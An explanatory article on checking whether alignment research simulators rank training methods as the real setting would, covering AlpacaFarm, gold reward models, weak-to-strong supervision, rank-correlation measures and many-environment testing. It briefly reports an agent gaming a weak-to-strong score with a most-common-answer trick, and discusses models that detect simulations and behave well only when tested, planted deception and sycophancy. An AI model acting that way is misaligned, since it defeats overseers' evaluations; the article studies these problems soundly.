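# Validating the simulators used to choose alignment training methods

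## What alignment research simulators are and what they are used to decide

Alignment training is the stage of building an AI system in which developers adjust an already capable model to behave as they intend, for example by following instructions and not deceiving its users. Trying each of the many methods on a leading model, with real people judging the results, would cost more than most teams can spend, so researchers compare the methods in a research simulator, or testbed. A testbed is an artificial substitute for the target setting, which is the real models, people and uses for which a method is being chosen. Each method gets a score in the testbed, and the scores give a method ranking.

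Suppose a team wants its model to deceive people less and has a few dozen candidate methods, but can do only one full-scale run. It tries all the candidates on a small model and picks the one that scores best. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) did roughly this in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, with AI agents as the researchers. The agents proposed 163 methods for reducing deception. Each was used to train Gemma-2-2B, an open model with about two billion parameters, for about 30 minutes on one processor. A leaderboard ranked the methods by how much of the gap to a perfect score they closed on several public benchmarks. Chen and colleagues then took the top-ranked methods, picked the one that did best on another benchmark hidden from the agents, and tried it on a model 4.5 times larger.

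If the small model's ranking is wrong, the team uses its one large run on the wrong method. It may never learn of the mistake, because nobody ran the other methods at that scale. The team therefore needs rank fidelity, which is agreement between the simulator's ranking of methods and the ranking the same methods would get in the target setting. This need grows as generating ideas gets cheaper. An agent in this study cost about $4 an hour, and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, concluded from a similar earlier experiment that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing ideas to designing evaluations.

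### How alignment training works

Developers first train a language model to predict text in a very large collection. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as instructions paired with good answers. Many methods then add preference data, which developers collect by showing people an instruction with two of the model's answers and asking them to mark the better one. Developers use thousands of these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a numerical score, with higher scores for answers people would probably prefer.

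The methods differ in what they do next. Best-of-n sampling leaves the model unchanged, draws n answers to each instruction and keeps the one with the highest reward. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, changes the model step by step toward higher-reward answers, usually with a penalty for moving far from the original model. Direct preference optimization skips the separate reward model and trains on the comparisons directly. A reward model only estimates human judgment, so if a method optimizes for its reward too strongly, the measured reward keeps rising while true quality falls. Researchers call this overoptimization.

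### What stands in for what

The most obvious thing to simulate is the people who compare a model's answers. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses commercial language models instead. Its 13 simulated annotators differ in the underlying model and the wording of the prompt. Dubois and colleagues flipped a quarter of the resulting preferences at random because they thought training methods should have to handle disagreement and noise. A thousand simulated judgments cost $6, about a fiftieth of the human price. The researchers wanted the simulator to rank training methods as humans would, rather than to produce a good model from simulated data. To test this, they ran each method once with simulated preferences and judges and once with human preferences and judges, and found that the two rankings largely agreed.

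In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labellers with a reward model of six billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, from three million to three billion parameters, on those labels. They could then optimize against a small model and measure the gold score at every point, which would have taken an enormous number of labels from people. The gold model is deliberately larger than the others. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this imitates the fact that human preferences are too complex for the learned reward model to capture. That paper used the same setup to test whether combining several reward models reduces overoptimization.

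A different worry is that future models will outrun their human supervisors. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, represented this by letting a small model supervise a large one. They fine-tuned the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained the large model on those imperfect labels. For comparison they also trained the large model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling. The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

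PGR = (student's performance − weak teacher's performance) / (ceiling − weak teacher's performance)

With a teacher at 60% accuracy and a ceiling of 80%, a student that reaches 70% has a PGR of 0.5. The setup needs no human labellers and works with any pair of models, so results come quickly. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), AI agents searched for methods that raise PGR, with the weak model representing humans and the strong one representing models much smarter than humans. Burns and colleagues named two ways this analogy fails, both of which make the testbed easier than the problem it represents. Future models will probably know human behaviour well enough to copy their supervisors' errors, while today's large model may not be able to copy a small model's errors easily. The large model has also been trained on a great deal of human-level work, so its abilities may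 be unusually easy to draw out.

Some failures are rare or hidden in ordinary models, so researchers create them on purpose. They train a language model to have a known flaw, much as biologists breed mice with a disease, and call the result a model organism. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 Anthropic post that argued for the approach, lists as one use testing which alignment techniques catch or remove deception that the experimenter already knows is there. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), researchers planted flaws in models and measured each flaw before and after applying several methods that train a model toward consistency. Two of the methods reduced reward hacking (exploiting a faulty measure of success) in 80% of runs. Every method increased sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) more often than it reduced it. A team that had tested only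 on reward-hacking organisms would have chosen a method that tends to increase sycophancy.

Simulated users stand in for the people who talk to a finished model. *MIMESIS* (2026) is about learned user simulators that serve as training environments for interactive agents. Other researchers use simulated conversations for scoring. Chen's group checked its winning methods with Petri, an open-source tool that runs multi-turn adversarial scenarios. Anthropic describes such evaluations as only proxies for real-world misalignment.

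### Evaluating the process instead of the model

The most ambitious stand-in is a whole simulated world. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggested building a broad suite of simulated environments with different pitfalls, with the eventual goal of developing one architecture that learns to avoid catastrophe in all of them. *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, a forum post, proposed placing agents in simulated worlds where human panels judge how they treat each other without the agents knowing.

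In *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, a talk to other safety researchers, Adam Kalai (2025), who works on safety at OpenAI, proposes evaluating the process that produced a model instead of the model itself. His reason is that a model may be smarter than its evaluators, which makes it difficult to evaluate. The process is the code that people wrote to train and align the model. Evaluators would run this code from the beginning in many environments, each with its own synthetic training data, simulated actors and a small program that checks whether the outcome was a failure. A failure could be unfair treatment, a malicious actor using the AI to kill everyone, or the AI taking control, and evaluators could judge it by comparing the world with the AI to the same world without it. Code could then check a principle such as "don't let the AI take control".

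If a process passes in many environments, that gives a statistical guarantee about other environments of the same kind. The guarantee extends to the real world only if the real world is plausibly one of that kind, and nobody knows how to ensure this. Kalai argues that relying on one careful simulation of reality is worse, because it gives no guarantee if it is wrong, while a wide range of simulations may still catch the problem. The talk included no experiments, and no paper supported this version of the idea. Kalai also conceded that every environment needs its own expensive training run, that simulators may be too strict or too simple, and that developers would have to agree to take part.

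The shift from judging models to judging training processes matters even if nobody ever builds such worlds. A benchmark score measures one trained model. The team with one full-scale run will use the winning method again on a different model, with different data, rather than deploy the small model it tested. Its ranking is therefore already a judgment about processes, usually based on one or a few environments.

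### What agent-based models have in common with testbeds

For decades, social scientists and ecologists have argued about how to check simulators, mostly agent-based models, in which many agents follow rules and the overall result arises from their interaction. David, Fachada and Rosa (2017), in *Verifying and Validating Simulations*, use as an example the political scientist Robert Axelrod's model of how culture spreads. Actors sit on a grid, and each has a culture, represented as a list of five features. The more alike two neighbours are, the more likely they are to interact, and when they do, one adopts a feature of the other. Regions of shared culture form even though no rule specifies them, and Axelrod studied how their size depends on conditions such as the number of features.

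Even in this toy model, the programmer has to decide whether the actors move one at a time or all at once, and what happens at the edge of the grid. David and colleagues point out that what looks like a coding mistake may only be one of several possible readings of the model's description. They add that social simulations can be very sensitive to such details, and that data on the real society may be hard or impossible to collect.

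Alignment testbeds have the same problems. AlpacaFarm and the gold reward model both stand in for human judges, but by design, one flips a quarter of the preferences at random and the other always prefers the answer with the higher score. For model organisms, *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a finding by Szablewski and colleagues that interpretability results (conclusions about a model's inner workings) depend strongly and unpredictably on how the experimenters trained the organism. The parts of a testbed also interact, since a different annotator produces a different reward model, which has different errors for the training method to exploit. Often the target of the simulation can't be observed. A model that deceives well will not show it, and nobody can yet observe humans supervising a system far more capable than they are.

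Testbeds differ from Axelrod's model in several ways, some of which are advantages. Axelrod's actors are entirely invented, whereas a testbed trains a real neural network, often with the code that would run at full scale. Researchers can also sometimes run the experiment that a testbed simulates, as Dubois's group did when it paid human annotators, but they can't rerun the spread of a culture.

Other differences make the testbed harder to trust. Unlike Axelrod's actors, capable language models can notice that they are in a simulation, according to *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), and this weakens any conclusion about how they behave elsewhere. In one of that paper's countermeasures, the simulator drafts several next moves, revises them using a copy of the tested model's comments on their realism, and continues with the most realistic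 one. Also, when agents try hundreds of methods against one simulator in search of high scores, some methods will score well by exploiting its defects. In the weak-to-strong experiment, Anthropic caught an agent ignoring the teacher and telling the strong model to give the most common answer to a maths problem, because the agent had noticed that this answer was usually right. Doing so could raise the PGR without teaching researchers anything about supervision.

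### Verification, validation and context of use

Verification is checking that the code does what its description says. For AlpacaFarm, this includes checking that the PPO program implements PPO and that a quarter of the preferences are flipped. Validation is checking that the simulator represents its target well enough for a stated purpose, which here means that the simulated annotators resemble people in the respects that decide which method wins. A testbed can pass either check and fail the other. In practice the two are hard to separate, because a surprising result may come from a programming error or from the design itself, and the output alone seldom shows which.

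David and colleagues hold that neither check makes sense apart from the simulation's purpose. The context of use states that purpose as the specific question the simulator is meant to answer and the decision that depends on the answer. An example is "Which of these six methods should we run with human annotators on this model?" The question "Is this a good simulation of human feedback?" is too vague to test, because a simulator may be good enough to choose among the six methods but useless for deciding whether a product is safe to release.

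### Three claims a simulator may support

The weakest claim is that an effect can occur. One clear case is enough to support it, even if the experimenter steered heavily to get it. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* distinguishes such existence proofs from evidence about likelihood, which requires the flaw to appear in realistic training, ideally while developers are trying to prevent it. For example, a model that deceives after being explicitly trained to do so is proof that deception is possible, but little evidence of how often it will arise or which remedy works best.

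A far more demanding claim is how large an effect will be. Gao and colleagues made predictions of this kind. They measured how far optimization had moved a model from its starting point by d, the square root of a standard statistical distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). For best-of-n sampling they found that the gold score follows

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on things like the size of the reward model. The score climbs, peaks at d = α/2β and then falls. They settled on the formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000 and then tested it on n up to 60,000, so it was a prediction in the proper sense. But it predicted the gold model's score. Whether human approval would follow the same curve, with the same constants, is a further question that an experiment without people cannot answer.

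The claim that method A beats method B lies between these. To support it, the simulator only has to rank the two methods correctly, even if all its scores are wrong. Fairly accurate scores don't guarantee a correct ranking. If two methods differ by one point and the simulator errs by three, it can easily reverse them. Roboticists already test simulators' rankings directly. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), on models that turn images and instructions into robot movements, compares 11,800 simulated trials with 1,115 physical ones to see whether simulated benchmarks predict which model does better in reality.

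The claim also needs a fixed basis of comparison, because which method does better depends on what the team holds constant. In the gold-model experiments, best-of-n improves faster than reinforcement learning as distance from the starting model increases. When the methods are compared at the same score from the small reward model, reinforcement learning starts behind but reaches a higher peak.

A successful trial of the winning method also does not show that the ranking holds for larger models. When Chen's group moved to larger models, it compared the selected method with the untrained model, and the method kept its advantage. That is good evidence that the method works at the larger size, but one of the methods it beat on the small model might have done even better. A team with a single full-scale run most needs to know whether that is so, and finding out requires running some of the losing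 methods on the larger models too.

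## What a simulator must get right for its ranking of methods to hold

Before a team uses its one large training run on the method a testbed ranked first, it would like proof that the testbed is right. Modellers in other sciences have long disagreed about whether such proof is possible. Rykiel (1996), writing about ecological models, found that some authors considered validation essential, some considered it impossible, and others thought tests could only show that a model is wrong.

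### Why nobody can prove a simulator true

*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argues that verifying a numerical model of a natural system is impossible. Its examples are models of groundwater and rock chemistry, which governments use to judge whether a nuclear waste site will stay safe. It uses "verification" to mean showing that a model is true, which is far more than checking its code.

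They argue that this is possible only in a closed system, where nothing unknown can affect the result. Mathematics is closed in this sense. A groundwater model is open, because the rock has been measured in only a few places and assumptions fill the gaps. In their example, an author promises to stay home and revise a paper if it rains. It rains, and a visitor who finds the house empty decides that the promise was false. In fact, the author's mother had died, and the promise didn't account for such events. When a model's prediction fails, the fault may likewise lie in its main idea or in any of the assumptions around it.

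Oreskes and colleagues argue that a successful prediction is harder to interpret than a failed one, because different models can give the same output and two errors in one model can cancel out, often without anyone being able to tell. Successful predictions are still evidence for a model, and stronger evidence when they are numerous and varied, but they never prove that it is correct.

Some parts of an alignment testbed are closed, so a programmer can check them directly, for example by confirming that best-of-n sampling returns the highest-scoring of n answers. The claim that simulated annotators stand in for people is open, and errors can cancel there too. Suppose the annotators like long answers more than people do, but the small model in the testbed writes shorter answers than the large model will. The testbed may then give a realistic approval rate by accident. The large model won't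 have the short answers that offset the annotators' bias.

Calibration, which means adjusting a model until its output matches observations, does not solve this problem. Some hydrologists split their data, tune the model on one half and call it verified if it then matches the other half. Oreskes and colleagues point out that the match is usually poor at first, so the modellers tune again and the second half becomes part of the calibration, a result they call "forced empirical adequacy". A team that rewrites its annotators' prompts after every disappointing check against human judgments makes those judgments part of the calibration in the same way.

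Sargent (2013), in *Verification and validation of simulation models*, asks only that a model be accurate enough for its intended purpose, and advises setting the required accuracy before building the model, or very early on. For a testbed, the requirement might be that the method it ranks first scores within one point of the best candidate in the target setting. A team that sets this margin after seeing the results can always choose one that its testbed meets.

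These positions differ less than they seem to. Sargent accepts that a model can be valid under one set of conditions and invalid under another, and that accuracy under many tested conditions does not guarantee accuracy under the rest. The sceptics' remaining point is a practical warning that a full-scale training run is always a new condition, so earlier tests cannot guarantee the simulator's accuracy there.

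A robotics study shows how much a ranking can depend on test conditions. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) tested models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements of a simulated robot. In six of the ten tasks in one standard benchmark, the object to be picked up starts in the same place in every trial. The researchers moved the objects by 4 to 12 centimetres, keeping only positions where a separate model usually succeeded. With default settings, X-VLA had a higher success rate than π0.5 on the standard positions, 99.0% to 85.7%. On the new positions, π0.5 had the higher rate, 40.2% to 22.3%.

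When Ide and colleagues trained π0.5 further on a single task, its success rate stayed at 100% at the benchmark's standard positions but fell from 93.3% to 34.7% at new ones. Anyone comparing training methods only at the standard positions would have judged this one harmless.

### How two simulators can fit the same data and pick different winners

When several models fit the same data, philosophers say that the data underdetermine the choice between them. Windrum, Fagiolo and Moneta (2007), in *Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models*, give an example from economics. Nelson and Winter's 1982 model of competing firms and conventional growth models both reproduce the broad history of output, capital, labour and wages, but they make very different assumptions about how firms decide. Either will do if the aim is only to reproduce that history, but they may predict different effects for a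 government considering a research subsidy.

Alignment training is also an intervention. It pushes a model toward answers that were rare or absent in the data researchers used to check the simulator. A made-up example with simple numbers shows what can go wrong.

Suppose human judges have compared many answers from an ordinary model, and that every 100 words of those answers contain one useful fact. The judges prefer longer answers. They may like length, or facts, or some mixture, which can be written as

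score = w × (words / 100) + (1 − w) × facts

where w, between 0 and 1, is the weight on length. In the collected answers, the number of facts always equals the number of words divided by 100, so the score comes out the same for every w. One team could build simulated judges that care only about length and another could build judges that care only about facts. Both would fit the human choices equally well, however many more answers of this sort they collected.

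Now the teams compare two training methods. Method P produces 400-word answers with three facts, and method Q produces 250-word answers with four. The formula gives P a score of 3 + w and Q a score of 4 − 1.5w. P therefore wins if w is above 0.4 and Q wins if it is below, but the validation data cannot determine w.

Calibration would not help here. In what Windrum and colleagues call indirect calibration, modellers keep every parameter setting that reproduces a chosen set of facts about the world, which in this example would be every value of w. Windrum and colleagues also warn that calibration leads modellers to favour whatever is easy to measure. A team can count words automatically, while counting useful facts takes work, so it could easily end up with judges that reward length only because it is easier to measure.

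A footnote in the same paper has a more useful idea, which Windrum and colleagues credit to an anonymous referee. Validation succeeds for a particular policy question if every model that the data don't rule out gives the same answer. By this standard, nobody has validated the choice between P and Q. But suppose a third method, R, produces 450-word answers with four facts. Its score, 4 + 0.5w, is higher than P's at every value of w and never lower than Q's, so the team can choose R without learning what the judges like.

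To decide between P and Q, the team needs new human judgments on answers where length and factual content don't vary together, such as a padded and a compact version of the same content. More generally, requiring a simulator to reproduce several different regularities at once rules out more rival mechanisms.

The referee's test covers only the models somebody thought of building. If real judges also reward flattery and every simulator leaves this out, the simulators may agree and all be wrong. Windrum and colleagues make a similar point about calibration, that choosing the best-fitting model from a family can give bad results if the true model isn't in the family. *Validation of Agent-Based Models in Economics and Finance* (Fagiolo, Guerini and colleagues, 2017) reports substantial advances in validation in the decade after the Windrum survey. Better statistics can make fuller use of the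 data, but in the example above the data contain no information about w.

### How much detail a simulator needs

One response to underdetermination is to build as much knowledge of the target as possible into the simulator, but modellers disagree about whether this is wise. Axelrod (2005), in *Advancing the Art of Simulation in the Social Sciences*, defends the KISS principle, "keep it simple, stupid". He argues that when a simulation gives a surprising result, researchers need to understand everything that went into it, and others need a realistic chance of replicating it. Edmonds and Moss (2005), in *From KISS to KIDS*, respond with "keep it descriptive, stupid". They would start with the model that relates most directly to its target, drawing on all kinds of evidence, including anecdotes and expert opinion, and simplify only where the model and the evidence justify it.

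Adding detail to a model makes it harder to tell which assumption caused which result. Windrum and colleagues also note that a model with enough adjustable parts can produce almost any result, so a good fit means little. But simplifying a model is a mistake if it removes something that determines the answer. Axelrod makes an exception to simplicity for simulations meant to predict interest rates or train a supertanker's crew, where accuracy matters more. David and colleagues likewise consider parsimony good practice for abstract models of a broad class of phenomena, but possibly inappropriate for a model of one specific case.

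Alignment researchers often adapt an existing simulator, a practice economists call TAPAS ("take a previous model and add something"). The study of reward-model ensembles, for example, reused the gold-model setup from Gao's group. Reuse makes results easier to compare, but any flaw in the original carries over into the later work.

A testbed for choosing a method is closer to the interest-rate model than to Axelrod's model of culture, because somebody is going to act on the output. But it only has to get the order right, and this makes it possible to say which details matter. Write a method's score in the simulator as

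simulator score = target score + shared error + method's own error

An error that is the same for every method cancels when one method's score is subtracted from another's. The simulator therefore ranks two methods correctly as long as the difference between their method-specific errors is too small to reverse the true gap. It has to include whatever affects the methods differently, but it can leave out anything that affects them all equally, however important that is in the world.

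Random noise in human judgments can change a simulator's ranking of methods, depending on where the noise occurs. If the judges who score the finished models reverse a quarter of their verdicts at random, a method that would have won 60% of its comparisons wins 55%, and one that would have won 80% wins 65%. All the gaps shrink by half, but the order stays the same. The same noise in the training data may change the order, because some methods may learn more from the mislabelled examples than others. A simulator therefore needs to model noise in its training data accurately, but it can model noise in its judges roughly if it runs enough comparisons.

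### Measuring whether the order is right

Suppose a team has tried five methods in the target setting and in three different simulators. The scores here are invented.

| Method | Target setting | Simulator X | Simulator Y | Simulator Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 48 | 68 | 71 |
| B | 69 | 43 | 70 | 70 |
| C | 66 | 41 | 71 | 65 |
| D | 55 | 30 | 56 | 42 |
| E | 40 | 22 | 41 | 53 |

Simulator X's scores are off by 23.6 points on average, but it ranks every method correctly. Simulator Y's scores are off by only 2.4 points on average, but it reverses the order of the best three methods. A team that checked only how close the scores were would prefer Y and choose method C, which is six points worse than method A.

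Spearman's correlation compares each method's rank in the simulator with its rank in the target setting. With n methods and no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n(n² − 1))

In simulator Y, A falls from first to third, C rises from third to first, and the others keep their places. The squared rank differences add up to 4 + 4 = 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. ρ is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones.

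Kendall's correlation (τ) is instead the number of pairs of methods in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Five methods make ten pairs, and simulator Y puts three of them in the wrong order (A and B, A and C, B and C), so τ = (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4.

Neither correlation reflects how far apart two misordered methods are in target score. Roboticists use a measure that does, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each method, they find the largest gap in target score between it and any method that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it. They then average these gaps over all the methods. In simulator Y the largest gap is 6 points for A, 3 for B and 6 for C. D and E are in the right order relative to every other method, so their gaps are zero and the MMRV is 15/5 = 3 points. The best possible value is zero.

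| | Simulator X | Simulator Y | Simulator Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's ρ | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Kendall's τ | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| MMRV, in points | 0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Points lost by choosing the simulator's winner | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Simulator Z's only mistake is swapping D and E at the bottom of the ranking. Z still picks the right method, but its MMRV is twice as bad as Y's because the target scores of D and E are 15 points apart. MMRV is a good measure for a team that cares about the whole ranking, but a team that will use only the winner should look at the last row, which shows the loss from trusting the simulator's choice.

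The methods included in a test have a large effect on these figures. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which uses the scores themselves instead of ranks, is 0.97 between simulator Y and the target setting, but −0.98 without D and E. These two weak methods produce nearly all the apparent agreement, because any reasonable simulator can distinguish a score of 40 from a score of 70. Adding poor methods can also inflate rank correlations. If the team adds five more, all in the right order, Spearman's ρ rises from 0.6 to 0.95, Kendall's τ rises from 0.4 to 0.87, and the MMRV halves, but the team still chooses C and loses six points.

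Adding a very strong method has a similar effect. One that scores 95 everywhere raises ρ for simulator Y to 0.77. If that method is too expensive to use at full scale, the team must choose among the other five, and Y ranks those no better than before. Anyone reporting a correlation should therefore also report it for the serious contenders alone, although it will be uncertain with so few methods. With five methods, a simulator that ordered them at random would do at least as well as Y on Kendall's measure about 24% of the time.

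### Why the winner looks better than it is

So far we have treated each score as exact, but training a model twice with the same method gives different scores because of chance differences, such as the order of the training examples. When a team picks the method with the highest of many scores, it tends to pick a method whose score was raised by luck.

Suppose a simulator scores 150 methods once each, slightly fewer than the 163 that Chen's agents proposed. If each method's score were averaged over endless runs, the averages would have a standard deviation of 2 points across methods. Noise in a single run also has a standard deviation of 2 points. If both are normally distributed and independent, the observed scores have a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.83 points. The highest of 150 normally distributed values is typically about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, so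 the winner's observed lead over the average method is about 2.6 × 2.83 = 7.4 points.

Half of the variance in the observed scores comes from real differences between methods, since 2²/(2² + 2²) = 1/2. On average, then, half of the winner's lead is real, or about 3.7 points, and the team should expect the lead to fall to about that level if it runs the winner again. The best of the 150 methods typically has a real lead of about 5.2 points, so because of noise, the method the team picked is typically about 1.5 points worse than the best one.

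That 3.7-point lead is still a lead in the simulator. Suppose the methods' scores in the target setting also have a standard deviation of 2, and that their correlation with the noise-free simulator scores is r. The winner's expected lead in the target setting is then r × 3.7. If r = 0.6, that is about 2.2 points, less than a third of the lead shown on the leaderboard.

By the same arithmetic, beyond a few repetitions the team gains more from improving the simulator than from running it again. Running each of the 150 methods four times halves the noise and raises the expected lead in the target setting from 2.2 to 2.8 points. Trying 1,500 methods once each gives the same 2.8 points but takes two and a half times as many runs, and the lead on the leaderboard is then 9.4. With the original 150 methods, removing the noise altogether would raise the expected lead only to 3.1 points, while a better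 simulator, with r = 0.9, would raise it to 3.3 with single runs.

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the correlation is as strong among the highest scores as it is elsewhere. Under overoptimization, it is weaker there. The methods at the top may rank there because of a defect in the simulator, as with the most-common-answer trick in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment. Repeating the run would not expose such a method, because it would score well every time. Testing the top methods on a different simulator might expose it, provided that simulator does not share the defect.

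### What passing in many environments guarantees

Kalai also proposes using many simulators, by running a whole training process in a wide range of artificial environments. He left the details of his theorem out of the talk, but a simple version needs only a few lines.

If a process fails in a fraction ε of the environments in some distribution, the chance that it passes in all of n independently drawn environments is (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1%, this chance first drops below 5% at n = 299, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.0495. After 299 draws without a failure, the team can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%. In general, the team needs about 3/ε draws at the same confidence, so showing that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000 would take roughly 30,000 draws, each of which is a complete training run in Kalai's scheme.

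The 95% describes the 299-draw test, which will wrongly pass a process with a 1% failure rate about one time in twenty. If a team tests 100 such processes, about five will pass by luck. To keep the chance of any false pass below 5% across 150 candidates, the team needs 797 draws without a failure for each. The test also does little to rank the processes that pass. A process that fails in 0.5% of environments and one that fails in 0.1% can both pass, and the result gives no reason to prefer either.

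All of this assumes that the draws are independent. Suppose a team writes ten basic scenarios and generates 30 variants of each, and whether a process fails depends only on the scenario. The 300 environments are then in effect only ten draws, so passing all of them supports an upper limit of about 26% on the failure rate, not 1%.

The guarantee also applies to the real world only if the real world counts as a draw from the same distribution. Kalai compares the approach to finding out whether something works for him by trying it on many humans, or even many animals. Because he is human, a random sample of humans can support a statistical claim about people like him. But results from mice, however large the sample, are informative only if there is a separate reason to think the treatment works the same way in both species.

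A weaker assumption is that no kind of environment is more than k times as likely in reality as in the simulated distribution. The real failure rate is then at most k times the simulated one, so with k = 10 a limit of 1% becomes 10%. But if the real world has a feature that none of the simulations has, no finite k exists and this argument gives no limit. A feature that is rare in the simulations is almost as bad. Suppose only one simulated environment in 200 contains an AI that is more capable than its overseers, and a process fails in every such environment. The process still has a 22% chance of passing all 299 draws, but it will fail in reality if the real world has that feature.

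Being a simulation is one such feature, and it is hard to remove because every simulated environment has it and the real world does not. A process might produce a model that behaves well whenever it notices that it is in a simulation, and badly otherwise. If the model can recognize every environment as a simulation, it will pass whether 299 or 30,000 are drawn, and its passes will be no evidence of how it behaves in the real world. More variety doesn't solve this unless the model finds at least some of the environments convincing.

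Kalai is still right that variety helps to catch problems, because a failure in any environment is worth investigating. But a series of passes cannot support a real-world figure such as 1% without evidence that the simulations resemble the real world in the ways that make the process fail.

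## Simulators compared with real people and real machines

To find out whether a simulator resembles its target in the ways that matter, researchers have to run the same methods in both and compare how the methods rank in each. Few do, because it means running the experiment that the simulator was supposed to make unnecessary.

### AlpacaFarm and human feedback

Dubois and colleagues paid to compare AlpacaFarm, their 2023 simulator of human feedback, with real people. The design of their test is still current, although the models they used are long out of date. They based five of their 13 simulated annotators on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The annotators' prompts differ in format and in the number of worked examples, and two tell the annotator to prefer long or short answers. The order of the two answers is random, because language models tend to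 favour whichever comes first. For training data, the simulator also replaces half of the labels with coin flips, which reverses a quarter of all labels.

The researchers started from LLaMA 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, which they had fine-tuned on 10,000 examples. Simulated annotators and paid crowdworkers each labelled pairs of its answers, and the researchers trained separate models on each set of labels. They then compared each model's answers to 805 instructions with Davinci003's, using simulated judges for the models trained on simulated labels and human judges for the others. The human labels for training cost $3,000, and each human evaluation cost $242.

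| System | Win rate in simulation | Win rate with people |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration (fine-tuning on best-of-n answers) | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples (the starting model) | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME (fine-tuning on preferred answers) | 36.6% | 37.9% |

Dubois and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.98 between the two rankings of ten systems. They did not train four of these systems: GPT-4, ChatGPT, the older Davinci001 and the original LLaMA. For those four, the rankings differ only in who judged the outputs, and the human win rates range from 6.5% to 69.8%, so any reasonable judge would get most of the order right. Without them, the correlation is 0.94, based on the remaining six systems in the table. Two of these six were trained only on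 example answers, without preference labels.

The simulator put the remaining four methods, which all learn from feedback, in the right order. A random ordering would do this one time in 24. With human judges, neighbouring methods were 4.4 to 7.8 points apart. In simulation, PPO led best-of-1024 by only 1.8 points, about the standard error of each score, so a different set of instructions might have reversed their order.

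Direct preference optimization tied with PPO at 46.8% in simulation, but the table of human results has no entry for it. The researchers also dropped two other methods before the human test because they had done poorly in development. This saved money, but nobody knows whether methods that do poorly in the simulator would have worked with people, and a team needs to know that if it uses a simulator to discard most of its candidates.

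The simulator made its largest mistake, of almost 17 points, on ChatGPT. Simulated annotators put ChatGPT 14.6 points ahead of the PPO model, while people put it 2.2 points behind. Dubois and colleagues do not count this as a major error, because they would not expect a small LLaMA model to beat ChatGPT by much. But the simulator is supposed to predict what people will choose, so a gap this large still matters. One possible reason for it is that the simulated annotators favour answers from the model they run on, and four of them run on ChatGPT. This bias matters less when all the methods being compared start from the same model and data.

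The human result may be the anomaly. The researchers had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters so they would fit into the simulated annotators' prompts, and human and simulated annotators both tend to rate long answers higher. In AlpacaEval, a later evaluator with slightly different simulated annotators, ChatGPT without the limit wins 89% of its comparisons and the PPO model wins 44%. The limit was set for the simulator, but it probably changed the human ranking too.

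### Why noisier labels gave a better ranking

Researchers usually check a simulated annotator by counting how often it agrees with people. Before random noise was added, the pool of 13 simulated annotators matched the majority of three human annotators 65% of the time. A single human matched that majority 66% of the time, and the best single GPT-4 prompt matched it 68% of the time. A team going by these figures would choose one good GPT-4 prompt and leave out the noise.

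Dubois and colleagues found that using a single GPT-4 prompt as the annotator gave a misleading comparison of methods. With human labels, win rates eventually fell as the methods overoptimized, and the noisy pool of simulated annotators reproduced this. With the single GPT-4 annotator, win rates never fell, and best-of-1024 looked much better than PPO, in strong disagreement with the human results.

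The reason is that noisy labels make preferences harder for the reward model to learn. If annotators prefer one answer 90% of the time, reversing a quarter of the labels lowers that share to 70%. This halves the margin over an even split and makes individual labels vary more, so a reward model needs roughly nine times as many comparisons to measure the margin with the same relative precision. With a fixed number of comparisons, its errors are larger, and a method that searches through 1,024 answers is more likely to find one that the reward model badly overrates. The GPT-4 annotator's preferences are unusually easy to learn because its labels differ from its own majority vote only about 10% of the time, compared with 35% among people and 43% in the noisy pool.

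To set the amount of noise, the researchers tried reversing 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of the labels, and kept 25% because it was the lowest rate that produced overoptimization. Because they calibrated the simulator to reproduce this pattern, its success in doing so is only weak evidence that it is accurate. The matching order of the four methods is better evidence, although not fully independent, since the comparison between PPO and best-of-n depends on how much the methods overoptimize.

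The gold reward model experiments of Gao and colleagues suggest another cause of overoptimization. Their gold model never contradicts itself, yet methods still overoptimized against the smaller reward models trained on its labels. In AlpacaFarm's simulator, overoptimization comes mainly from noisy labels. A team choosing a remedy needs to know which simulator is closer to real training. If noise is the main cause, collecting several labels for each pair may help most, while if the reward model is too small, a larger one may help more. Neither set of experiments settles this, because Gao's used no human labels and AlpacaFarm's human runs show only that overoptimization also happens with people, not what causes it.

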